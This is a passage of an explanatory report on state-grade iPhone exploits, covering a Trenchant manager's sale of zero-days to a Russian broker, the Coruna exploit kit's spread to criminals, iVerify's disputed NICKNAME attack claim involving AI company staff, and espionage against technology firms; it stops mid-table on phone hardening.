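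Williams was promised more than $4 million in total under the contracts and received at least $1.3 million. Over roughly the same period, his job at Trenchant paid more than $2.25 million, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*.

Trenchant kept its valuable code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams copied the code to a portable hard drive at the offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, encrypted it, and sent it to the broker. An air gap can stop an outsider who controls an employee's phone, but this one did not stop Williams, a manager who had legitimate access and could carry out a drive.

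The company's investigation concluded that nobody had broken into the network. Trenchant had assigned Williams to oversee the person conducting the investigation. In June 2025, days before meeting the FBI about the theft, Williams agreed to sell another tool for $500,000. In July he told agents that the thief had most likely copied the code to an external drive. He confessed when they later confronted him with evidence that he had copied it that way himself.

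Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame and lost his job. The subordinate was probably the developer whom Apple warned, since the circumstances match. Williams's confession makes the developer's denial more believable, though the public documents do not show whether the stolen tools included the Chrome exploits.

On 24 February 2026, a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* adds that he had to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery. The court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on what Williams had told the FBI two of the tools were worth.

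The defence argued that the tools were commercial products, that he had chosen the ones least likely to cause harm, and that nobody had shown he knew or intended that they would reach the Russian government. The last argument is hard to accept from someone with his background, because Operation Zero publicly advertised that it sold to the Russian government.

The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner on the day Williams was sentenced. According to MeriTalk, the Treasury said the broker had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Williams had discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he later sold the Russians at least one more tool. The court records do not identify the tools or the devices they attacked.

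### Three users of one kit

Google found three groups using the exploit kit Coruna during 2025. An exploit kit combines exploits with code that examines each visiting device and chooses the exploits that work on it. Coruna has five complete chains for iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, which Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023. The table groups Coruna's 23 exploits by their function in the chain.

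| Job | Number of exploits |
|---|---|
| Read and change the memory of a page in Safari | 5 |
| Get past the signatures that protect addresses in that memory | 5 |
| Escape Safari's sandbox | 2 |
| Attack the kernel (one of these only leaks information) | 6 |
| Bypass the Page Protection Layer | 5 |

Google's list gives no CVE number for eleven of the 23.

Coruna lacks Triangulation's iMessage exploit, so it is not a zero-click attack. Attackers using it had to get the phone's owner to load a web page containing the kit.

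Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it in highly targeted attacks. The Safari exploit that Google recovered used a flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024, so by then it worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them for more than a year.

In the summer, Google saw the same kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of online shops, local services and sellers of industrial equipment. A hidden frame on these sites loaded the exploits only for selected iPhone users in a particular area. Google attributes these attacks to a group it suspects of spying for Russia.

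By the end of the year, a group of thieves operating from China had put the kit on many fake financial websites. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The thieves attacked visitors regardless of location. They left a debug version of the kit on one site, with readable code and the exploits' internal names. Google learned from this version that the developers probably called the kit Coruna.

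The thieves' implant searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for the series of words that can restore a cryptocurrency wallet. It could read QR codes in saved pictures and load modules for 18 wallet apps. Its log messages were in Chinese, and some of the comments looked as if an AI model had written them, but the exploits came with extensive documentation in native English. The thieves most likely obtained the exploits from someone else and added their own program for stealing money.

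Google does not know how the kit spread, but thinks the case points to an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. The three groups may not have got the kit in the order Google noticed them. One group may have passed it to the next, or all three may have bought it from the same seller.

### Kaspersky's evidence for a shared author

Coruna uses CVE-2023-32434 and CVE-2023-38606, the kernel and hardware flaws from Triangulation. This overlap alone does not connect the two, because the details had long been public and other researchers had written exploits for the flaws without seeing the attackers' code. Some of the addresses in Google's report were still distributing Coruna when the report came out, so Kaspersky downloaded and decrypted the whole kit and compared it with the Triangulation exploit its analysts had captured.

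It concluded that one of Coruna's five kernel exploits was the Triangulation exploit with many small changes. The newer version identifies the phone's operating system more precisely. It has new checks for iOS 17.2 and for Apple's A17 and M3 processors, which came out in autumn 2023, months after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. It also has a new check for the fourth beta of iOS 16.5, in which, according to Kaspersky, Apple stopped the exploit.

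One of the kit's five kernel exploits includes code to recognise iOS 17.2, even though it stopped working in iOS 16.5. Kaspersky found that all five come from the same source code and differ only in the flaws they use. When the developers added support for newer phones to the shared code and rebuilt the kit, the additions ended up in the old exploit too.

Two of the other four exploits date from after the discovery of Triangulation, so someone kept developing the framework after its earlier exploits stopped working on updated phones. Kaspersky also found similar code in parts of Coruna outside the kernel exploits, which suggests that one team designed the kit as a whole.

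The framework may be much older than the exploits in it. Its code can request exploits for 32-bit processors, which Apple began to replace in iPhones in 2013, although those exploit files are missing. The old code in TriangleDB is consistent with an older framework.

Kaspersky's comparison makes it very unlikely that someone wrote Coruna's version from public descriptions of Triangulation. Someone working from those descriptions could have reproduced the method but would have been unlikely to write the same code. Outsiders still have to trust Kaspersky to some extent, because its analysis describes the similarities without printing the matching code.

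Kaspersky (2026) told the press it was confident that the same author had created the kernel exploits in both Coruna and Triangulation, and Larin said the original developers had expanded the code. The company was more cautious in its technical analysis, where it "assume[s]" that Coruna is an updated version of the framework used, at least to some extent, in Triangulation.

The caution is justified, because anyone who had bought or stolen the source code could have added exploits and rebuilt the old ones, with the same result. The original developers still most likely wrote the updates, because a new owner would have had to learn a complicated framework and find or buy more kernel flaws. But the code can't show whether its developers changed employers or sold their work.

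### Who built Coruna

Rocky Cole of iVerify told WIRED that Coruna had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other modules publicly attributed to the US government. He also thought English speakers had written it. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes these remarks. English-speaking developers could just as well be British or Australian as American, and Cole did not say which modules he meant.

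Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed the Coruna kit, at least in part. They spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss their work. They also said that "Coruna was definitely an internal name of a component", according to TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna*.

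This is the best public evidence about the kit's origin, since it comes from people in a position to know. But they recognised the name after Google had published it, which makes it weaker evidence than if they had mentioned it first. Nobody has published a document or code sample from Trenchant that would confirm their account.

Schneier took TechCrunch's report to mean that the kit was definitely American, and wrote that a Trenchant employee seemed to have sold it to the Russian government. The evidence doesn't establish this, because Williams sold tools to a broker and the court records don't identify the tools.

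Williams is still an obvious suspect, but the facts that point to him would look much the same if Coruna had leaked in another way. His sales lasted from 2022 to 2025, which covers the period when the developers made their latest visible changes to Coruna. The buyer was a Russian broker that resold at least some of the tools, and a suspected Russian group was using Coruna by the summer of 2025. However, Google first saw Coruna being used by a surveillance company's customer, and it isn't known whether that company got the kit from a broker, the developers or someone else.

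If Kaspersky and the former employees are both right, the case for Western involvement in Triangulation is stronger. Trenchant sells to the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If it wrote the Triangulation kernel exploit, one of these countries probably ran the campaign. That would not confirm the suggestion in Russia's and China's accusations that the NSA ran it.

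Each step in this argument could be wrong. Different people might have written the two kits. Trenchant might have built a part of Coruna that has nothing to do with Triangulation. Someone other than Trenchant's usual customers might have carried out the attack, since exploits leak. If each step had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were right would be only about 51%.

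If the Trenchant theory is right, there is also less reason to think Apple helped. A company whose business is finding flaws in iPhones could have found these without Apple, although the theory doesn't explain how Trenchant learned of the undocumented hardware registers.

### When an exploit gets a second owner

Apple fixed the Triangulation kernel flaw in June 2023. Twenty months later, Google found the first parts of the Coruna exploit kit, and within another year thieves were using it on anyone who visited a website that hosted it. Unlike the Triangulation attackers, the thieves had no reason to be selective, because any phone might contain a cryptocurrency wallet.

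Coruna continued to spread after Google exposed it. Roshan and Stein of the advertising-security company Confiant describe one operation in *MoldyRoost* (2026). Between May and November 2026, its operators used more than 480 advertising domains to attack people in over 47 countries. Source code they left exposed on a server sorts iPhones by iOS version, from 13.0 to 26, and assigns each one to Coruna or one of three other kits. A comment in the code about one of these, SilkPath, reads "fills post-Coruna gap".

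In a separate attack on 16 November, criminals hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations to steal payment card details and attack iPhones with Coruna and a newer kit, DarkSword. Staff could therefore have come across the exploits on a legitimate company's website. Criminals got hold of DarkSword even more quickly than Coruna. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and a newer version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, according to *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026).

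A receptionist's or junior engineer's phone might therefore be infected with tools that originally belonged to a state, even if no intelligence service has any interest in them. Thieves looking for cryptocurrency may also gain access to the employer's systems. DarkSword can copy passwords from an iPhone's keychain, which may include some for company services, as Pogorelec points out. The thieves could then sell this access to someone who knows what the company is worth.

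Updating iOS protects against Coruna, which Google says does not work on the latest version. The kit also stops running if the phone is in Lockdown Mode. An organisation can block outdated phones, including employees' own, from opening work accounts. It should also check for old devices that are still logged in, such as an iPhone that someone has replaced and given to a child. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) reports that WhatsApp also plans to make people with vulnerable versions of iOS update.

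Once Apple fixes a flaw, other attackers have a reason to study it, and owners of an exploit for it have less reason to keep the exploit secret because updated phones are immune. The exploit's value then depends on how many people have not updated. Staff may still conclude that the update can wait, because Apple's notices often say that attackers used the flaw only against specific people, and they are not among them.

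The case against Williams shows a danger that updates cannot remove. Operation Zero paid for working exploits and for support to keep them working. If the manufacturer did not know about the flaws, a buyer could have used the exploits against fully updated phones, perhaps while Trenchant's legitimate customers were still using them rather than years later.

A buyer with a working zero-day would probably not give it to thieves straight away, because using it on thousands of people makes discovery much more likely. Google obtained the complete Coruna kit only after the thieves had spread it widely. Another intelligence service has more reason to use a new exploit sparingly, against people whose phones are worth the risk of the exploit being discovered. A company with secrets that several states want may be in as much danger from an exploit's second owner as from its first, and the second may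 target different staff.

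## The disputed iPhone attacks that included AI company staff

On 5 June 2025, the phone-scanning firm iVerify (2025) said it believed an attacker had targeted six iPhones in the United States and the European Union. Their owners worked for political campaigns, media organisations, governments and AI companies. Apple says there was no attack. This appears to be the only public claim of zero-click attacks on people at AI companies.

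iVerify named none of the people or their employers. Its announcement refers to AI companies in the plural, while Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* mentions only one. Nobody has said publicly what the AI employees did or what their phones could reach.

The number of affected phones is also uncertain. According to the announcement, four of the six had a rare type of crash and the other two showed "clear signs of successful exploitation". iVerify's technical report, *What's in a (Nick)name*, states only "moderate confidence" that someone tried to attack these phones and that at least one attempt succeeded.

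### A race between two updates

iPhone users can share a name and photo with the people they message. When someone changes theirs, their contacts' phones receive a "nickname update". The phone downloads the new data from iCloud and passes it through BlastDoor, a sandboxed service that checks incoming messages. A process called imagent, which handles iMessage traffic, then adds the update to its lists and announces the change to other parts of the system.

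Imagent runs several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. Suppose Anna changes her photo twice within a second. While one thread is still packaging the list that contains her first update, another replaces that entry and releases its memory. The first thread then follows an address to data that no longer exists. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which thread acts first.

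The process usually crashes. But an attacker who could fill the released memory with their own data might get imagent to treat it as genuine and eventually run the attacker's instructions. iVerify named the flaw NICKNAME. It compared versions of iOS and found that iOS 18.3 makes an unchangeable copy of each list before announcing it, so later changes to the list cannot affect what the first thread is reading.

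An attacker would have needed more than this flaw. iVerify acknowledges that they would probably also have had to find out where imagent kept its data in memory, because iOS randomises the location. In its tests, the firm could send a nickname update only after the sender and recipient had been in contact, and it did not know how an attacker would get around this. iVerify describes no test in which its researchers caused the crash themselves or took control of a phone.

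### What a crash log can show

A crash log is a file that iOS saves when a program stops unexpectedly. It lists the functions that were running and the memory address where the program failed. From these logs, iVerify could tell that corrupted memory had caused imagent to crash while it was handling nickname updates.

The logs do not contain the updates or identify who sent them. They also cannot establish intent, because a failed exploit and two updates that coincide by chance can corrupt memory in the same way. A phone without such logs may still have been compromised, since a successful exploit may not crash anything and attackers can delete the logs afterwards.

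iVerify captured no exploit, and Orr's *iMessage flaw may have allowed for zero-click targeted attacks* (2025) notes that the company found no spyware on the phones. In better-documented cases, investigators captured the exploit, as Citizen Lab did with BLASTPASS, which Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) recounts.

### The notification and the emptied folders

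One of the phones that crashed belonged to a senior government official in the EU, who received a threat notification from Apple about thirty days later. The notification is the best evidence that at least one of the owners was a target, because it comes from Apple's own investigations. But Apple's notifications don't tell users which flaw the attackers used, and attackers had other iMessage exploits. In April 2025 Apple notified a group of users that included two journalists, whose phones Citizen Lab then examined for its report *Graphite Caught*. Attackers had targeted them with Graphite, spyware made by the company Paragon, through a different iMessage flaw, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions.

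The official may therefore have faced an attack unrelated to the crash. iVerify also suggests that another exploit could have caused the crashes as a side effect of sending many messages in quick succession. In that case, there would have been an attack, but it would not have used NICKNAME to get into the phones.

The other main evidence comes from a single phone, whose owner iVerify does not describe. Twenty seconds after the crash, something began changing folders that hold message attachments. Within another twenty seconds it had changed 16 of these folders and two that hold information about chats, and all 18 were later found empty. Kaspersky had seen a similar trace in Operation Triangulation, where an attachment folder changed during an infection and was empty afterwards.

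iVerify acknowledges that the owner might simply have deleted many messages at once, though it points out that this happened well outside business hours. An iPhone can also delete old messages automatically. The firm says the pattern appeared "relatively unique", but it gives no figures for how often folders on other phones empty themselves after a crash. It could have looked, since more than half of the imagent crashes in its data had nothing to do with nicknames.

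The report also says the deletions followed a crash "on two occasions", but its timeline supports only the first. About 80 days later, more attachment folders changed on the same phone, but the only sign of a second crash is a record of an urgent report to Apple, dated a day after those changes began. If attackers were removing evidence, they left behind the crash log that exposed them, whereas the Triangulation attackers had a program that deleted such logs.

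### Why the crash's rarity proves little

iVerify's main argument is that the crash was extremely rare and appeared only on the phones of likely targets. It had collected logs from nearly 50,000 iPhones between April 2024 and January 2025. The technical report's table says that 0.0016% of these logs recorded the nickname crash, although the text says less than 0.001% and the announcement says 0.0001%. All three are percentages of log files, not of phones. Four phones in 50,000 is one in 12,500.

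Rarity alone is not evidence of an attack, because a bug that requires two updates to collide within a fraction of a second would be rare on any phone.

It is more striking that the crash appeared only among likely targets, but selection bias may explain this. People who fear spyware are more likely to install a scanner such as iVerify's, and organisations that states have already attacked are more likely to buy one. If most phones in the sample belong to likely targets, most random crashes will occur on likely targets' phones too.

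The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the crash struck four phones at random and independently of one another.

| Share of scanned phones that belong to likely targets | Chance that all four crashes hit likely targets |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0006% |
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 41% |

Chance is a very poor explanation if likely targets make up 5% of iVerify's users, but a good one if they make up 80%. iVerify does not publish the share. It says the overwhelming majority of its users are rank-and-file people, including consumers and employees of banks, technology companies, charities and government agencies, which would put the share of senior officials and executives near the low end of the table. But iVerify also describes the affected phones as belonging to people associated with *organisations* at heightened risk. By that standard, a junior clerk at a government agency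 counts as a likely target, and the share could be much higher. The firm seems to have chosen the description after seeing whose phones had crashed, which makes it easier to find one that fits them all.

iVerify's answer to the concern about bias is the size of its sample. It argues that about 1,000 phones would be enough to cover the common models, iOS versions, regions and habits, and it had 50,000. But a larger sample does not correct for bias if the additional phones come from the same kinds of customers.

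Campaign workers, journalists and officials also tend to have far more contacts than most people, and so receive more nickname updates. If updates arrive independently, someone with ten times as many contacts gets ten times as many updates and about a hundred times as many pairs that arrive almost together. An ordinary race condition could therefore crash the phones of well-connected people much more often than other people's, and these are also the people states want to spy on. iVerify thinks the crash occurs only in unusual circumstances, such as a rapid burst of updates, but it had not finished the tests that might show how unusual those circumstances are.

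The firm's reasoning also assumes that sophisticated attackers leave ordinary people alone. That was reasonable for an expensive iMessage exploit in 2024, but it may be less so for future cases, because iVerify itself has reported that spyware increasingly hits ordinary people (Starks, 2026, *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone*).

### Apple's denial

SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* quotes Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, as saying that the company had thoroughly analysed iVerify's information and "strongly disagree[d]" that anyone had attacked Apple's users. He said that data from Apple's devices pointed to a "conventional software bug", which Apple had fixed in iOS 18.3, and that iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence.

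Apple is much better placed than iVerify to settle the question because it receives crash reports from users around the world. If the crash occurred across all iPhones at the rate iVerify found, it would have affected about 80,000 phones in every billion. Even if only a small fraction of their owners shared reports, Apple would have seen the crash on many phones of no interest to spies. If attackers had caused the crashes, Apple would have seen only a few, mostly on the phones of prominent people. Apple says its data supports widespread crashes rather than attacks, but it has published no numbers that outsiders could check.

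Apple has an interest in its phones appearing safe, and it has played down attacks before. In 2019, Google's Project Zero described an operation that might have compromised thousands of iPhones a week. Apple accused Google of creating a false impression of "mass exploitation" (Segarra, 2019, *Apple Accuses Google of ‘Stoking Fear Among All iPhone Users’*). But Apple regularly admits that attackers have used a flaw, as it did with those in Triangulation. Hiding this flaw after fixing it would be odd, though admitting to an attack on an American political campaign would be more embarrassing than most such admissions.

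### What outside experts said

iVerify wrote that several independent parties had vetted its findings, and named the iOS security expert Patrick Wardle. By iVerify's account, these experts were confident that attacks on phones are real and are happening in the United States. Someone could agree with that and still doubt that NICKNAME was one of them.

NowSecure (2025), another company that sells mobile security, called the analysis credible and said the crashes resembled those from earlier attacks such as FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS. It then wrote as though the attack were an established fact, which iVerify itself had not done. CERT-EU summarised both positions and described iVerify's evidence as circumstantial.

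No independent researcher seems to have argued Apple's side publicly in any detail. Outside researchers gave a more useful review of an earlier dispute, in which the security company ZecOps said that attackers had exploited flaws in the iPhone's Mail app and Apple said it had found no evidence of this. 9to5Mac's *Security researchers agree iPhone Mail vulnerabilities may have been exploited* reported that two leading researchers agreed with Apple that the flaws were not enough on their own, but thought attackers might still have used them. NICKNAME, too, could have been one link in an exploit chain, but nobody has found the other links.

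### The weak link to China

iVerify said it lacked the evidence for a clear attribution but that the circumstances could point to the Chinese Communist Party. Klepper (2025), in *‘The world is in a mobile security crisis’*, reports that the attackers left no clues to their identity. The suggestion rests entirely on who the victims were.

SecurityWeek reported that Chinese state hackers had previously targeted all of the victims, but iVerify said only that each victim met at least one of three conditions: they had been a target before, did business that was of interest to the Chinese Communist Party or against its interests, or had engaged in activism against it. Any large American AI company would meet the second condition. The first is also broad, because Chinese hackers had recently broken into American phone networks in a large campaign known as Salt Typhoon. Russia and the customers of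 mercenary spyware companies would also be interested in campaign staff, journalists and European officials. China's government denies accusations of cyberespionage in general.

### The public record on AI labs

As of early December 2026, no spyware infection of an AI lab employee's phone appears to have been publicly confirmed. NICKNAME is at most a suspected case. iVerify has not said whether the AI employees' phones were among those with signs of a successful attack, and the notification it describes went to someone other than those employees.

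The public cases of spying on the AI industry involve other methods:

- In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). An infected phone on the table could have recorded the same meetings.
- That month, the security company Proofpoint said a China-aligned group had posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal AI policy experts' logins, as Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported. The hackers were after the experts' cloud accounts, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*.

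AI companies evidently expect more state espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting people with intelligence backgrounds.

Lab employees may also have been caught up in wider campaigns. *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that APT29 attacked phones in 2026 through websites, including that of a major American chemical industry association and a fake site for the 250th anniversary of US independence. The article names no AI lab among the targets, but a hacked website can infect visitors from any employer.

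The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. An infection becomes public only if someone detects it and discloses it. Citizen Lab, which has exposed many of the known cases, mainly helps journalists and activists. A company would more likely hire a private firm, which would keep the results confidential. The company might also not want its investors or the attackers to know what it had found.

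Suppose someone detects one infection in ten, and one in five of those becomes public. Each infection would then have a 2% chance of becoming public. If ten lab employees had infected phones, there would be about an 82% chance that none of the infections became public. With a hundred infected phones, the chance would be about 13%. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each infection is discovered independently. In practice, one discovery often exposes a whole campaign, as it did at Kaspersky after about four years, so the chance that no infection becomes public is higher than these figures suggest.

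## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Four public cases involve actual or suspected state attacks on the phones of people at security and technology organisations. Investigators captured the exploit in only one, Operation Triangulation.

| | Kaspersky | National Time Service Center | Trenchant developer | NICKNAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Russian security company | Chinese institute that broadcasts Beijing Time | American maker of exploits, which had fired him | AI companies, media, governments, political campaigns |
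| Targets | Several dozen staff, including managers and researchers | More than ten staff, including a network administrator | One developer of iPhone exploits | Six people, whose jobs are mostly not public |
| Delivery | Zero-click iMessage attachment | Flaw in a phone's messaging service | Unknown | Possibly rapid iMessage nickname updates |
| Evidence of a phone attack | Strong: captured exploits and implant, fixes from Apple | Weak: no published traces from the phones | Moderate: a warning from Apple, no public forensic report | Weak: crash logs and emptied folders; Apple denies an attack |
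| Attribution | Weak: Russia blames US intelligence without published proof | Weak to moderate: code on the computers resembles NSA tools | None | Very weak: a tentative link to China, based on who the victims were |
| How it came to light | Odd traffic on the office Wi-Fi | Not explained | Apple's threat notification | Crash logs from a phone-scanning firm |
| Move into the employer's systems | None, according to Kaspersky | Yes, according to China | No public sign | No public sign |

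Malware shows how an attack works but seldom who sent it. Kaspersky had the phones, the exploits and the implant but named no attacker, while China blamed the NSA without publishing any data from the phones. Intelligence agencies might know who was responsible, but they have reasons to keep their sources secret or to accuse a rival.

### Which findings have more than one source

The evidence is strongest for the exploits used against Kaspersky. Kaspersky captured them, Apple fixed the flaws they used, and Google later found a kit that contained a newer version of one of the exploits. Apple's fixes are the most important evidence, because Apple would have had good reason to dispute the flaws if it could.

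Kaspersky is the only source for the extent of the damage, the number of victims and the start date of 2019. News articles, such as ITPro's *Kaspersky traces spyware attack on staff iOS devices back to 2019*, only repeat the company's findings.

In the NICKNAME case, Apple and iVerify agree that the flaw existed but disagree about whether anyone exploited it. According to Axios, iVerify consulted several large technology companies and four EU government bodies before publishing. Axios does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they agreed with iVerify. iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole described the findings to Axios as "a body of circumstantial evidence".

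The evidence for the attack on the Trenchant developer is his account of Apple's warning. Apple has little to gain from telling customers that spies are targeting their iPhones, so such a warning is some evidence of an attack. His former manager's guilty plea confirms that exploits leaked from the company, which makes the developer a more plausible target but does not show whether his phone was attacked.

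In the time centre case, the whole account of how the attackers got from phones to the network comes from the Chinese state. Other investigators could search their own records for the server addresses that CNCERT published, but the attackers used those servers only after the phone attacks had ended.

### Attacks on technology staff that did not use phones

States were already targeting such employees through their computers. Two of the operations below predate the first known traces of Triangulation, and the third overlapped with that campaign.

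**Duqu 2.0** was an intrusion into Kaspersky's network in 2014, which the company discovered in early 2015. It began with one employee in a small Asia-Pacific office. In *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015), Kaspersky suspects a phishing email, because the attackers had wiped a victim's mailbox and browsing history. The first computers had all available updates, so the company thinks the attackers used a zero-day. Another zero-day apparently turned an ordinary account into a Windows network administrator's account. The attackers could then push a small backdoor to most of the computers and install a full spying platform on the ones that interested them. Their code altered Kaspersky's antivirus driver in memory so that the product ignored the malware and protected it from being shut down. According to Kaspersky's *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0*, the main aim was to spy on the company's technologies,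 research and internal processes.

The British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ targeted Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company. GCHQ's leaked slide deck *Mobile Networks in World* describes the plan. The agency looked for staff in the company's network operations centre and in "areas related to maintenance or security", and noted which websites they used. According to the journalist Gallagher (2015), it used intercepted cookies, small files that websites store in a browser, to identify three engineers. It then redirected them to a fake LinkedIn page that infected their computers. GCHQ wanted to control the core routers for mobile roaming so that it could intercept the data of people using smartphones abroad. Investigators eventually found more than 120 infected systems, including the routers.

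**North Korea's approaches to security researchers** relied on friendship. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) describes how hackers whom Google attributes to a North Korean government-backed group set up a research blog and several Twitter profiles. They invited specialists to work with them on software flaws and sent them a programming project containing malware. Other researchers only followed a link to the blog, and the attackers got into their computers even though Windows and Chrome were up to date. The Record's *Google: North Korean hackers are still targeting security researchers* reported that the group later created a fake security company. In a newer campaign, probably by the same group, the attackers kept up a conversation with one researcher for months, according to Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023). They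 moved from social media to encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, and sent a file with a zero-day once they had gained a target's trust. They had also published a free program-analysis tool that could download and run other code from their server.

These operations show that states choose people for the work they do and then look for a way to reach them. One way is through the phone, where a zero-click message spares the attacker months of conversation and does not require the victim to visit a particular website.

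An infection on a phone may also go unnoticed for longer than one on a computer. Kaspersky found the Duqu 2.0 intrusion within about a year and a half, while the infections of its staff's iPhones went undetected for about four years. The comparison is rough because the attackers and their methods differed. But both cases involve the same company, which could install its own security software on its computers but not on its iPhones.

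Belgacom also has by far the strongest attribution of any case here. GCHQ documents name the company and describe the operation, and some code names in GCHQ's files also appear in the malware. Ronald Prins, whose company Fox-IT investigated the intrusion, told Gallagher that the evidence allowed only one conclusion. Without Snowden's leak, the public would probably have had only an expert's suspicion and a refusal to comment, much as in the Kaspersky case.

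### What the attackers wanted

An attacker may want to spy on a person, spy on a company's work, or get into the company's network. Nobody has published the orders behind the phone attacks, so the choice of victims is usually the best clue to the aim.

The NICKNAME phones belonged to people at quite different organisations. If someone did attack them, the aim was probably to learn whom these people knew and what they said. The aim is less clear in the case of the Trenchant developer, since an attacker might have wanted his private messages or his knowledge of iPhone flaws.

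Duqu 2.0 is the clearest case of spying on a company's work. The attackers looked for information about Kaspersky's planned secure operating system, its defences against state hackers and its investigations. Triangulation looks similar because its victims included managers and researchers, whose conversations would reveal much the same information. Google does not say what the North Koreans wanted, but their targets study software flaws and may have exploits for ones that nobody has reported to the manufacturer.

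Attackers who want access to a network choose different victims. GCHQ targeted the people who maintained Belgacom's systems, however junior, because of what their computers could reach. If China's account is right, the network administrator at the time centre was the same kind of target.

Attackers may hack a company only to help them attack others. GCHQ wanted access to Belgacom's routers so it could spy on the users of other phone companies. Kaspersky calls such victims "utilitarian" targets because attackers hack them to improve their own capabilities. One victim of the original Duqu malware in 2011 was a Hungarian company that issued digital certificates, which the attackers could have used to make malware look legitimate. An employee may therefore be worth attacking even if neither they nor their employer has secrets the attacker wants.

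On a phone, spying on an employee is hard to separate from gathering what is needed to enter the employer's network. A spy who put TriangleDB on a manager's phone to listen to conversations could also copy the stored passwords and decide later whether to use them. So even if the attackers seemed interested only in a person, the employer cannot assume that its network is safe.

### Too few cases, from interested parties?

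Four phone cases, only one of them well documented, cannot show how common such attacks are. Several of the organisations that publicised them also had an interest in selling a product or accusing a rival.

*A tale of two cybers*, an academic study of 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, supports this concern. Security companies wrote 629 of the reports. The study argues that these companies investigate only some threats and publish only some of what they find. They prefer new techniques and prominent victims because public reports advertise their paid services. The study quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at Kaspersky, who called the intended effect a "PR-coup".

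Companies' preference for reporting striking discoveries can create false cases, because a company looking for one may mistake a bug for an attack. It also makes the typical attack look more sophisticated than it is, since companies have little reason to write about dull ones. Triangulation, which used four zero-days and a hidden hardware feature, was almost certain to attract attention.

The central finding does not depend on the doubtful cases. Even if NICKNAME was an ordinary bug and China's account of the phones is wrong, the attack on Kaspersky's staff still happened. Not every victim sought publicity. Belgacom told Fox-IT to stop investigating soon after malware was found on its routers, and a confidentiality agreement kept the investigators from warning others. Belgacom issued its first press release on the day newspapers broke the story. GCHQ's slides were top secret and were not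 written to impress customers.

The table probably omits more real attacks than it includes false ones, because an attack that works as planned may never come to light. Belgacom found its intruders after an email server malfunctioned, and people familiar with the investigation thought the malware would otherwise have stayed for several more years. iVerify noticed crashes, and Kaspersky repeatedly saw the same odd traffic because the implant did not survive a restart. An attack that caused no faults and left no repeated pattern would be missing from the table. Since the table lists only a few cases, only a few can be false, but there is no such limit on how many are missing.

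How cases are discovered also distorts the picture of who the victims are. Patrick Wardle, who once worked for the NSA, told Turton and Rudnitsky that anyone attacking Kaspersky would "have to assume eventually you'd get caught". Most employers have no team of analysts comparable to Kaspersky's. Suppose states attack staff at 100 companies, ten of them security companies. If the security companies discover half of the attacks on them, the others discover one in thirty, and all disclose what they find, the public will hear of five security companies and three others. Security companies would seem to be the favourite target despite being only a tenth of the victims. The rates are invented, but any large difference in the ability to detect attacks has this effect.

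The method of delivery also affects how likely an attack is to be discovered. Antoniuk reports that researchers uncovered APT29's recent phone campaign after finding malicious code on the website of a Ukrainian gas company. Anyone who examines a hacked website may find such code. A zero-click message goes only to the victim's phone, and the attacker can delete it afterwards, so the public record probably understates zero-click attacks even more than attacks through websites.

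Counting the cases by country would also be misleading, because a state whose victims publish more can appear more often in the record. Turton and Rudnitsky point out that the US government and American companies often publish details of foreign hacking, while Russia, China, Iran and North Korea rarely publish technical details of alleged American operations.

The table's last row, on whether attackers used a phone to get into an employer's network, may be its least reliable guide to frequency. Only China says that they did. If attackers did this elsewhere with a stolen password, the company's records would show a valid login. Investigators might find the intruder on the computers, conclude that the password had leaked, and never examine the phone it came from.

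## How much protection a hardened phone gives

A fully hardened phone is a current model with the latest updates, the strictest optional protections and few apps, and the employer manages it with software that can check its settings. The strictest optional protections are Lockdown Mode on iPhones and its Android counterpart, Advanced Protection, which Google introduced in 2025. No public evidence shows that any of the infected phones described so far was fully hardened. The newest version of iOS on which Kaspersky saw a successful attack was 15.7, and Lockdown Mode arrived with iOS 16.

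Each measure interferes with a different part of an attack.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
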